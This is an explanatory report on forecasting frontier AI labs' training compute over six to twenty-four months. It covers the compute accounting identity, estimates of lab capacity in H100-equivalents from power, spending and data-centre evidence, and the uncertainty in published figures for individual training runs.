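# Forecasting the near-term growth of effective training compute at frontier AI labs

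## What is forecast and how the quantities fit together

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to make an AI model. The frontier labs, which build the most capable general models, are chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They have increased training compute steeply for years, and on the whole this has produced better models. A near-term forecast estimates how much compute a frontier lab will be able to put into a single model six to twenty-four months from now. Most forecasters begin by extending the curve of past training runs. But training compute is also the product of several quantities, including the number of chips, the time they run and how well the software uses them, which forecasters can check separately.

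### Terms

One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of such operations per second. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, and the total computation in a training run is measured in FLOP. Even specialists can mix up the two. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from Epoch AI, a research institute that produces much of the public data on this subject, defines FLOP in a footnote as "floating point operations per second" but uses it as a count in the main text. In this report, FLOP is always a count.

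A training run adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps using data. Pre-training does this with a very large and general body of text and other material. Post-training then adapts the model with narrower methods, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The final training run includes both stages but not the earlier experiments. Inference means running a trained model. *GATE* treats training as a fixed cost, because a lab can copy the finished parameters to any number of machines, whereas inference uses compute every time the model runs. The model's attempts during reinforcement learning are also inference, so a compute figure for a training run should come with a note on whether it includes them.

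Labs use many kinds of chips, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic (on numbers stored in eight binary digits) by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit is based on specifications, and real performance can differ. Memory and the links between chips also matter, particularly for inference, and Epoch AI introduced a separate index in November 2026 to account for them. Lab capacity is the combined peak speed of all the operating chips that a lab owns or rents, measured in FLOP/s or H100e.

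Physical training compute is the number of operations in a training run. Effective training compute multiplies that number by software efficiency relative to a base date. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a 2023 forecasting tool, defined effective FLOP as the physical FLOP that a given performance would have required if algorithms had not improved. If better methods now reach the same performance as at the base date with a third of the operations, software efficiency is 3, and a run of 10²⁷ physical FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP. An effective compute figure needs a stated base date because the same run has a different effective size relative to 2023 than relative to 2026. *GATE* also acknowledges that a single multiplier does not capture how the value of an improvement may depend on the scale of training.

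### The accounting identity

The quantities fit together in one line:

effective training compute = lab capacity (peak FLOP/s) × training allocation × utilisation × seconds of training × software efficiency

Training allocation is the share of capacity that the lab gives to the final run while it lasts. Utilisation here combines two factors. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the useful speed that the run achieves divided by the chips' peak speed. Goodput is the share of scheduled time left after failures and restarts.

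Take a run on 500,000 H100e, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, with 35% utilisation, for 120 days of 86,400 seconds:

500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 120 × 86,400 ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The 500,000 H100e in the example are the part of the lab's capacity allocated to the run. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so the run would take 29% of the capacity of a lab that size. The result is physical compute, and multiplying it by a software efficiency of 3 would give 5.4 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that 1,000 H100s at 30% utilisation produce around 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, the order of magnitude used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The example uses 500 times as many chips for twice as long, and its physical compute is more than a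 thousand times larger.

The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is roughly an H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas H100e counts are based on the 8-bit peak, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives as 1,979 trillion operations per second. Peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. If the same run used 8-bit arithmetic and still reached 35% of peak, it would perform about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. An H100e count alone therefore doesn't determine a run's FLOP, and a utilisation figure is of little use unless the reader knows which peak it is measured against.

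### Growth factors and doubling times

Since the identity is a product, growth factors multiply and their logarithms add. OpenAI's data-centre power rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, or about 3.1× a year. Its capacity in H100e rose about 4.1× a year, on Epoch AI's estimates. The remaining factor of 1.3 a year is the gain in computing speed per watt as OpenAI added newer chips. In base-ten logarithms, 0.49 for power plus 0.12 for efficiency equals 0.61 for capacity.

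For a yearly growth factor g, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g, and the growth factor over h months is g raised to the power h/12. The base-ten logarithm of g is the growth per year in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten.

| Yearly factor | Doubling time | OOM per year | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20.5 months | 0.18 | 1.2× | 2.3× |
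| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 0.40 | 1.6× | 6.3× |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 1.7× | 9× |
| 4× | 6.0 months | 0.60 | 2.0× | 16× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 2.2× | 25× |

The annual growth factor is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3× a year.

Claims about one factor's share of growth make sense only in logarithms. According to Epoch AI, longer training times account for about a third of the scaling of training runs since 2018. If the trend is 5× a year, or 0.70 OOM, a third of it is 0.23 OOM, so longer training times alone contribute about 1.7× a year.

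### The two limits on capacity

A lab's capacity is the smaller of two amounts: the chips it can pay for and the chips that have been made, housed and connected to power. If a lab has money for 3 million H100e and its suppliers can deliver 2 million, it gets 2 million. Supply is then the binding constraint, meaning the limit reached first, and relaxing any other limit adds no capacity. Multiplying growth in spending by growth in chip supply would count the same chips twice.

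The limit at any time is the lower of the affordable and deliverable amounts, and which one is lower can change within the forecast period. If the affordable amount in this example doubles every year while the deliverable amount quadruples, the two meet after seven months, and from then on money is the limit. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model* multiplied spending on a run by FLOP per dollar and by algorithmic progress, and capped spending at a share of world output, but its specification had no term for the number of chips that suppliers could deliver. That simplification is tolerable over decades but can be badly wrong over a single year.

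For any one lab, the limits partly depend on each other. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five largest developers together had less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. A rich lab can therefore outbid other users and grow faster than the industry. The same article names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of chips in 2026. Spending can quickly shift existing chips from one user to another, but it increases the world's supply much more slowly.

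### Why the horizon is six to twenty-four months

That slowness makes forecasting the near term different from forecasting to 2030. Epoch AI's 2025 article on lead times put the delay at about half a year for a purchase of tens of thousands of chips, one to two years for a data centre, two to three for a very large one with its power plant, and four to five for a new leading-edge chip factory. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives 2.1 years for a gigawatt-scale site. So most of the large sites that will serve a training run eighteen months from now are already under construction, and the factories that will make their chips already exist. A forecaster can count these sites and factories, but for 2030 must predict what investors and governments will decide in the meantime.

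Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* describes how to forecast data center capacity from permit applications and visible construction progress. In mid-2026 data, Epoch expected OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene to grow from 510,000 H100e in May to about a million in November 2026, the Goodnight site that serves Google DeepMind to reach 2 million in October 2027, and Meta's Hyperion to open in January 2028 with 3.7 million. Counting capacity this way starts to become unreliable for the last two dates, because a delay of a few months would push either site outside a two-year forecast made in early 2026.

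Counting is also better for estimating total capacity than for predicting who will use it. In 2026, for example, xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic, which shifted capacity between two frontier labs without any new construction.

Forecasters now know more about the hardware than about the training compute they are trying to forecast, because a count of data centers doesn't show which training runs take place inside them. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the evidence behind such forecasts and found no training-compute figure for 19 of 27 closed systems (those whose developers keep the parameters private), including every closed release from 2026 in the sample.

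*GATE* treats training as a continuous flow, on the grounds that under exponential growth the latest additions outweigh everything before them. This is harmless in a twenty-year forecast but can cause errors in a one-year forecast, where the result depends on whether a particular training run has finished. If compute grows 5× a year, a six-month delay makes the forecast for a given date too high by a factor of 2.2.

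### A run, a research budget and a fleet

People use "a lab's compute" to mean any of three quantities: the largest single run, all the compute used for research and training in a year, or the lab's whole capacity including inference. In the example above, the whole fleet of 1.74 million H100e would perform 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, again assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and 35% utilisation. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference. At that ratio, research and training would get about 9.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The single run of 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP is 19% of that amount and 9% of the fleet's total.

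The 9% is lower than the 29% found earlier because the run occupies 29% of the chips for only a third of the year. The identity uses the 29%. A forecaster who instead uses an annual spending share from a company's accounts as the allocation will get a run about three times too small.

The research budget is larger than the final run because it also includes experiments, failed attempts and evaluation. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, which would make the run 25% to 83% of the total. That range is based mainly on older models such as GPT-3. Epoch AI has since estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research. The two estimates can both be right, since a lab's research budget also covers work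 that isn't tied to a particular model, but the older range is a poor guide to how a whole lab divides its compute today.

The three quantities can grow at different rates, but only for a limited time. In its article on lead times, Epoch AI argued that labs might keep growing their training runs at the long-run trend of 5× a year for one to two years after capacity growth slows, by giving training a larger share. If capacity grows 3× a year and the largest run 5×, with run length and utilisation fixed, the allocation has to rise by two thirds each year. Starting from 29%, it would reach 48% and then 80%, and in the third year it would have to exceed 100%. Training runs can also grow more slowly than capacity. A lab that uses most of its new chips to serve customers may quadruple its capacity but train a model only modestly larger than its last.

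Which quantity to forecast depends on the purpose. Planning power supply or chip orders requires a forecast of total capacity. Forecasts of when AI will gain particular abilities usually use effective compute, as the *Direct Approach Interactive Model* did, or start from the world's stock of chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI development, projected that this stock would grow tenfold from March 2025 to December 2027, then divided it among companies. Regulatory thresholds stated in FLOP apply to the physical compute used for a single model. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will rise from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, which could make a threshold at that level hard to administer. The run in the example is eighteen times that threshold. A fixed threshold in physical FLOP also does not account for software efficiency, so as methods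 improve, a run just below it can match what once took a run well above it.

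## Estimating the computing capacity a lab has today

Lab capacity is the first factor in the identity, so an estimate that is 30% too high makes the forecast training run 30% too large. Labs rarely disclose which chips they have, so outsiders have to infer a lab's capacity from the electrical power it uses, its bill for rented computing, the data centres it occupies, or its share of a parent company's chips. Epoch AI has done this for the five main frontier labs in its AI Chip Users explorer, launched in September 2026.

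### Electrical power

*A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, puts the company's computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. OpenAI's chart labels these as year-end figures.

The number of chips a gigawatt can power depends on which equipment the figure covers. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself, or 1,275 watts including its share of the rest of the server. Epoch AI adds a median of 14% for networking and other computing equipment, for a total of 1,453 watts of IT power. Facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI assumes that at peak it is 1.2 times IT power at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere, or roughly 1,740 to 2,030 watts per H100. A gigawatt could therefore mean 1.4 million H100s if it covers only the chips, 690,000 if it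 is IT power, and as few as 490,000 if it is facility power.

Friar did not specify whether she meant IT power or facility power. Epoch AI assigns a 90% probability to IT power, which the industry usually quotes. If she meant facility power, OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 could be as low as about a million H100e, which would be surprisingly little given its spending on cloud computing.

The next step is to work out which chips the power was running. OpenAI used almost entirely Nvidia chips through 2025, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. It divides the added power among the chip types, then divides each portion by the watts per chip. Epoch AI's inputs, together with Nvidia's published speed for the older A100, show how much the chips differ in computing per watt:

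| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 926 W | 0.32 | 2,940 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 1,450 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 1,330 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 830 |

Dividing OpenAI's disclosed power by Epoch AI's capacity estimates shows the change in its fleet:

| End of year | Power | Capacity (H100e) | Watts per H100e, whole fleet | Watts per H100e added that year |
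|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1,940 | |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1,550 | 1,410 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1,090 | 960 |

The 2023 figure is consistent with a fleet that used about half its power for A100s and half for H100s. The chips added in 2024 used about as much power per H100e as an H100 does, so nearly all of them were from the same Nvidia generation as the H100, Hopper. In 2025 OpenAI also added chips from the next generation, Blackwell, which includes the GB200. Epoch AI's median estimate of the mix at the end of 2025 has about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells, but the Blackwells supply more than 60% of the computing power.

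A forecaster should convert new gigawatts to H100e at the rate for new chips, because the fleet average includes older chips. A gigawatt of GB200s provides 1.2 million H100e, whereas the 2025 average of 1,090 watts per H100e would give 920,000. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, a single Blackwell chip, the B300, already makes up most of the computing capacity Nvidia sells.

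For the end of 2025, the 90% interval around OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million, or about a quarter either way. Rounding adds little to that uncertainty, but it adds a lot in earlier years. The 2023 figure of 0.2 GW is rounded and could be between 0.15 and 0.25 GW, so OpenAI's power capacity could have grown by between 2.2× and 4.3× in 2024.

The only comparable figure for Anthropic comes from OpenAI, a competitor with an obvious interest in a low number. In an April 2026 memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW in 2025 and would have 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW at the end of 2027, as reported in Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Anthropic defended its "disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure" in a response quoted in Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About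 Is Actually Kind of Sad*, but did not offer a figure of its own.

Epoch AI uses the 1.4 GW figure, with a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips used about half of the power, and Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs used the rest. This gives 865 H100e per megawatt and a total of 1.19 million H100e. The estimate depends more on the power figure than on the mix of chips, since raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers it by only 15%.

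### Spending on rented computing

A lab that rents its chips pays by the hour, so its capacity is roughly:

capacity in H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI relies on this method for Anthropic at the end of 2024, for which it found no power figure. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. When spending is growing this fast, the rate at the end of the year is well above the year's average. Epoch AI estimates it at $3.58 billion a year, and the price at $1.95:

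3.58 billion ÷ (1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 210,000 H100e

The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000. Using the total for 2024 instead of the year-end rate would have given 146,000, which is 30% lower.

OpenAI's power capacity is also known, so its accounts can be used to test the method. For the end of 2025, spending implies 1.64 million H100e, within 6% of the estimate from power. For the end of 2024, it implies 506,000, about a third more than the 384,000 that Epoch AI's documentation derives from power. OpenAI's capacity grew 4.5× in 2025 based on power but 3.2× based on spending, even though the two estimates for the end of 2025 nearly agree. A growth rate therefore needs the same method at both dates. Epoch AI's medians for Anthropic imply growth of 5.7× in 2025, but some of that may be an artefact of changing methods, because the starting estimate comes from spending and the final one from power.

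The two methods' results for Anthropic in 2025 are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI but, if the memo is right, had 74% as much power. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, that its chips may be cheaper, or that the companies may account for their costs differently, but nobody outside the two labs can tell which explanation is right.

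Price is the least reliable input in 2026. Contract prices in August 2025 were around $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. Google has since agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips. If these are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, they equal about 280,000 H100e, and the price is $4.50 per H100e-hour. Dividing that bill by 2025 prices would overestimate the capacity about threefold.

### Counting data centres

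Epoch AI finds large data centres through news reports, permits and satellite images. In the images, it looks for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. Air-quality permits often list the number and size of the generators, which gives a rough idea of the planned power. Images taken over time show when the roofs go on and when the cooling equipment arrives.

The cooling equipment also allows an estimate of IT power, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

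IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, size and fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other reference values it had, although it had tuned the model on some of the same data. It expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

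Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a single building. Comparing several independent sources is good protection against such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and settled on 147 MW.

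Even with a perfect count of data centers, we often couldn't tell which labs use them, because rental arrangements are often secret. Epoch AI's database is also incomplete, covering an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. So for a lab that rents from many companies, the count gives a minimum for its capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 470,000 H100e at Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana at the end of 2025, and probably most of another 200,000 in Mississippi. Together, these amounts make up a little over half of Anthropic's estimated total capacity.

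The method works best for SpaceXAI, which gets nearly all its capacity from two sites in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and whose parent, SpaceX, publishes figures for both. The main uncertainty is when a second batch of 110,000 Blackwells, equivalent to 278,000 H100s, started up at Colossus 2. It started between late 2025 and April 2026, and Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that some of it was running on 31 December.

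Extrapolating from one well-documented site to a whole fleet is riskier. Epoch AI previously estimated the total number of Trainium2 chips at about 2.5 million, based on what it knew of Project Rainier. When it switched to Amazon's own disclosures in March 2026, its estimate dropped to 1.4 million.

### A share of the parent company's chips

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use chips that their parent companies mostly own. Chip sales give a reasonable estimate of the parent's fleet, but the lab's share of it is hard to determine.

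For Google, Epoch AI starts with 4.98 million H100e owned at the end of 2025, three quarters of it in TPUs, and takes 69% as installed and running, which leaves 3.42 million. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's models and research use 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the other half:

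0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

and 46% of 3.42 million is about 1.58 million H100e. The 35% and 57% are largely guesswork. DeepMind's part of the Cloud half is the use of its Gemini models by businesses, which Epoch AI thinks is smaller than OpenAI's or Anthropic's inference. The other half includes DeepMind's research as well as Google's search, advertising and other products.

Other evidence on DeepMind's share is hard to reconcile. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone used about 40% of Google's total computing capacity. If half goes to Cloud, that would leave only 10% for consumer products, advertising and everything else. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports a $16.8 billion expense for 2025 that consists mostly of shared AI research. This expense is nearly 90% of OpenAI's research and development spending, and Google pays less for its chips than OpenAI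 does, so Epoch AI treats the figure as weak evidence that DeepMind had around a million H100e for research alone.

Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, of which 1.72 million were running. These chips serve both its AI lab and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users, which earn most of its money. The evidence on how Meta divides the chips consists of SemiAnalysis's models, some podcast remarks and a few statements by executives, most of them from before Meta's hiring drive for the new lab. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the lab gets 52% of the running chips, with a range of 33% to 81%. Even if the number of running chips were known exactly, that range would put the lab's capacity between 570,000 and 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI adds about 90,000 H100e for chips that Meta rents.

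### The five labs at the end of 2025

| Lab | End of 2024, median H100e | End of 2025, median H100e | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

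Epoch AI published these end-of-2025 figures when it launched the explorer. A separate run of its model, reported in the documentation, gives 635,000 for SpaceXAI. The top of the interval is 2.7 times the bottom for Meta, 2.5 times for DeepMind, 1.7 times for OpenAI and 1.3 times for SpaceXAI. The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either lab could have had the most computing capacity.

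Epoch AI calculates the intervals by drawing thousands of values for each uncertain input and taking the middle 90% of the results, as *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes. Many of the input ranges are judgements, and there is no record yet of how often the true value falls inside the intervals. For DeepMind and Meta in particular, the intervals mostly reflect how unsure Epoch AI is.

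The table's totals for OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in what they include. OpenAI's gigawatt figure probably excludes the computing Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that including it would add around 25%, and at most 50%. Adding 25% would bring OpenAI's total to 2.2 million H100e. Anthropic's total includes the chips on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve its models, because Anthropic pays for them. Epoch AI estimates that these chips make up roughly 10% of the total.

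It makes sense to leave computing on a partner's cloud out of a forecast of training compute, since the lab probably can't move it to a training run, though an estimate of the computing used worldwide to run OpenAI's models should include it. Without partner-cloud computing, Anthropic had about 1.07 million H100e and OpenAI had about 1.74 million.

### Contracts and later estimates

Most announcements in 2026 have been about capacity that does not exist yet. In the April memo, OpenAI told investors that it had identified more than 8 GW and planned to reach 30 GW by 2030. In August it leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The lease is for five times the total capacity OpenAI was running at the end of 2025.

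Company accounts separate capacity in use from capacity only under contract more clearly than press releases do. By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). It had spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year. An estimate of Anthropic's current capacity would therefore be close to zero if it counted only chips the company owns, and far too high if it counted every contract the company has signed.

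Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026. If all of OpenAI's additions were GB200s, it would have 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. That conversion is less reliable than it was for 2025 because OpenAI's fleet is no longer almost all Nvidia. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) lists AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras among OpenAI's suppliers, along with OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño. Jalapeño is for inference, so its power would count towards OpenAI's gigawatts without adding to the compute a training run can use.

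The outside forecast for Anthropic is well above the 3 to 4 GW in OpenAI's memo. At 865 H100e per megawatt, 3 GW would power 2.6 million H100e and 6 GW would power 5.2 million.

Anthropic's IPO filing allows an estimate of its computing capacity from spending, though it doesn't state that capacity in gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports annualized revenue of about $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute. Compute spending was therefore about $22 billion a year. At $1.50 to $2.50 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 1.0 to 1.7 million H100e on average over the quarter.

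Adding known expansions to the estimate for the end of 2025 gives a total at the top of that range. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier grew by about 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026, and the Colossus 1 rental added about 280,000 in May. With the 1.19 million from the end of 2025, that makes 1.67 million by mid-2026, not counting Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 or any other new capacity. Either Anthropic pays low prices under its older contracts, or the estimate for 2025 is somewhat too high.

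SpaceX measures its fleet by "nameplate compute draw", the number of installed chips times their power. Heffernan's *SpaceX* quotes a figure of 1.4 GW for 30 June 2026 from the company's quarterly report. Epoch AI estimates the fleet at 1.4 million H100e at about the same time, or 1,000 watts per H100e. That is about the IT power per H100e of a fleet made up mostly of Blackwells. Renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic left roughly 1.1 million H100e for SpaceXAI.

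In late September, SpaceX CEO Elon Musk said that Colossus 2 had 550,000 Blackwells, or about 1.4 million H100e. He expected up to 660,000 more by the end of December, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*. The full 660,000 would bring the site to about 3.1 million H100e, compared with the 1.8 million Epoch AI had forecast for early 2027. Some of this capacity is rented to other companies. Google's 280,000 H100e come out of SpaceXAI's share from October. The startup Reflection AI has rented a smaller amount since July, and Anthropic's deal covers part of Colossus 2 as well as Colossus 1.

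## Extrapolating the trend in past training runs

An estimate of capacity shows how much hardware a lab has, but not how much of it the lab will use to train one model. The simplest way to forecast that is to assume that training runs will keep growing at their past rate. To measure that rate, forecasters need figures for past runs, which developers of closed models rarely publish. The main public source, Epoch AI's models database, has a training-compute figure for 1,429 of its 3,731 models and a utilisation figure for only 63.

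### Estimating the compute of one run

If the developer discloses the size of the model and of its training data, the calculation is short:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or another 4 FLOP. If the lab goes through its data more than once, each pass adds to the token count.

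The rule applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, only the active ones count. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for instance, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token, so counting all of them would overstate its training compute by a factor of almost 11. Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which corresponds to about 36 trillion tokens.

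The other direct method is the hardware calculation from the accounting identity: chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation.

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 2-70B to allow both calculations. It trained 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. It also reported using 1.72 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At 312 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 40%, that gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, 8% less. The two results would match at 43.5% utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the database's guide to methods, recommends counting operations where possible, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation, typically 30% to 50% for large runs.

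The evidence about hardware is better for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 35% utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high ends give 5.0 × 10²⁶.

The number of chip-hours in a run can be estimated from its cost. Willison (2025) reproduced a statement from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model. If the cost was $40 million and an H100 rented for $2 an hour, Anthropic paid for 20 million chip-hours, which would produce about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 35% utilisation. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶.

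When a developer discloses none of these things, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute that corresponds to the model's score on each curve and takes the median of these estimates.

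Estimating training compute from benchmark scores tends to give figures that are too high for newer models, because better algorithms raise scores without extra compute. The result is closer to effective compute than to physical compute, so multiplying it by software efficiency counts the same improvement twice. For this reason, Epoch AI did not use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. Epoch AI also gives no figure for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because the extra inference they do before answering raises their scores too.

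### How large the errors are

Epoch AI tested the benchmark method by leaving out models whose compute was known and estimating their compute from the other models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with the 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP it used.

Epoch AI grades each record in the database by its 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within 10 and "Speculative" within about 31. It cites GPT-4 as a Speculative record because the estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Taken literally, that grade gives GPT-4 a 90% interval of 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP around the central estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵. But Epoch AI grades GPT-4 as Likely in its separate list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

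The largest runs have the most influence on a forecast, and their figures are among the least certain. Epoch AI has published two values for GPT-4.5, 2.1 × 10²⁶ and 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The lower one is based on benchmark scores and is below the range that the hardware implies. GPT-4.5 disappointed many users, and an estimate based on scores will be too low for a model that performs poorly for its size. If compute grows 5× a year, the gap between the two values equals nine months of growth. For Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, Epoch AI gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports outside estimates for xAI's largest run that range from about 10²⁶ to a "dubious" 10²⁷ FLOP.

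### What the figure includes

Epoch AI's totals cover pre-training, post-training and any earlier model that the developer built on. Reinforcement learning complicates the count because generating the model's attempts, called rollouts, also takes compute. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes another 6. A hardware estimate includes the rollouts if the chip-hours cover the whole run. Applying the 6 × parameters × tokens rule only to the pre-training data leaves out reinforcement learning.

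Hardware estimates can also be too high. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, count reinforcement learning as part of the final run but assume that chips work much less efficiently during reinforcement learning than during pre-training. They use 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5% to 20% and their appendix 1% to 10%. Applying a pre-training utilisation to every chip-hour would therefore overestimate the FLOP of a run with a long reinforcement learning stage.

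Labs also train on synthetic data generated by another model. Denain and Wu treat the cost of generating it as research spending that comes before the final run. A March 2026 copy of Epoch AI's database, described in DataHub's *API Access*, has separate fields for post-training compute and for the compute used to generate synthetic data. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) leaves open whether a small model's training compute should also include the compute used to train a larger model that produced its data. If it should, the totals for many of the smaller recent models are much higher than they appear.

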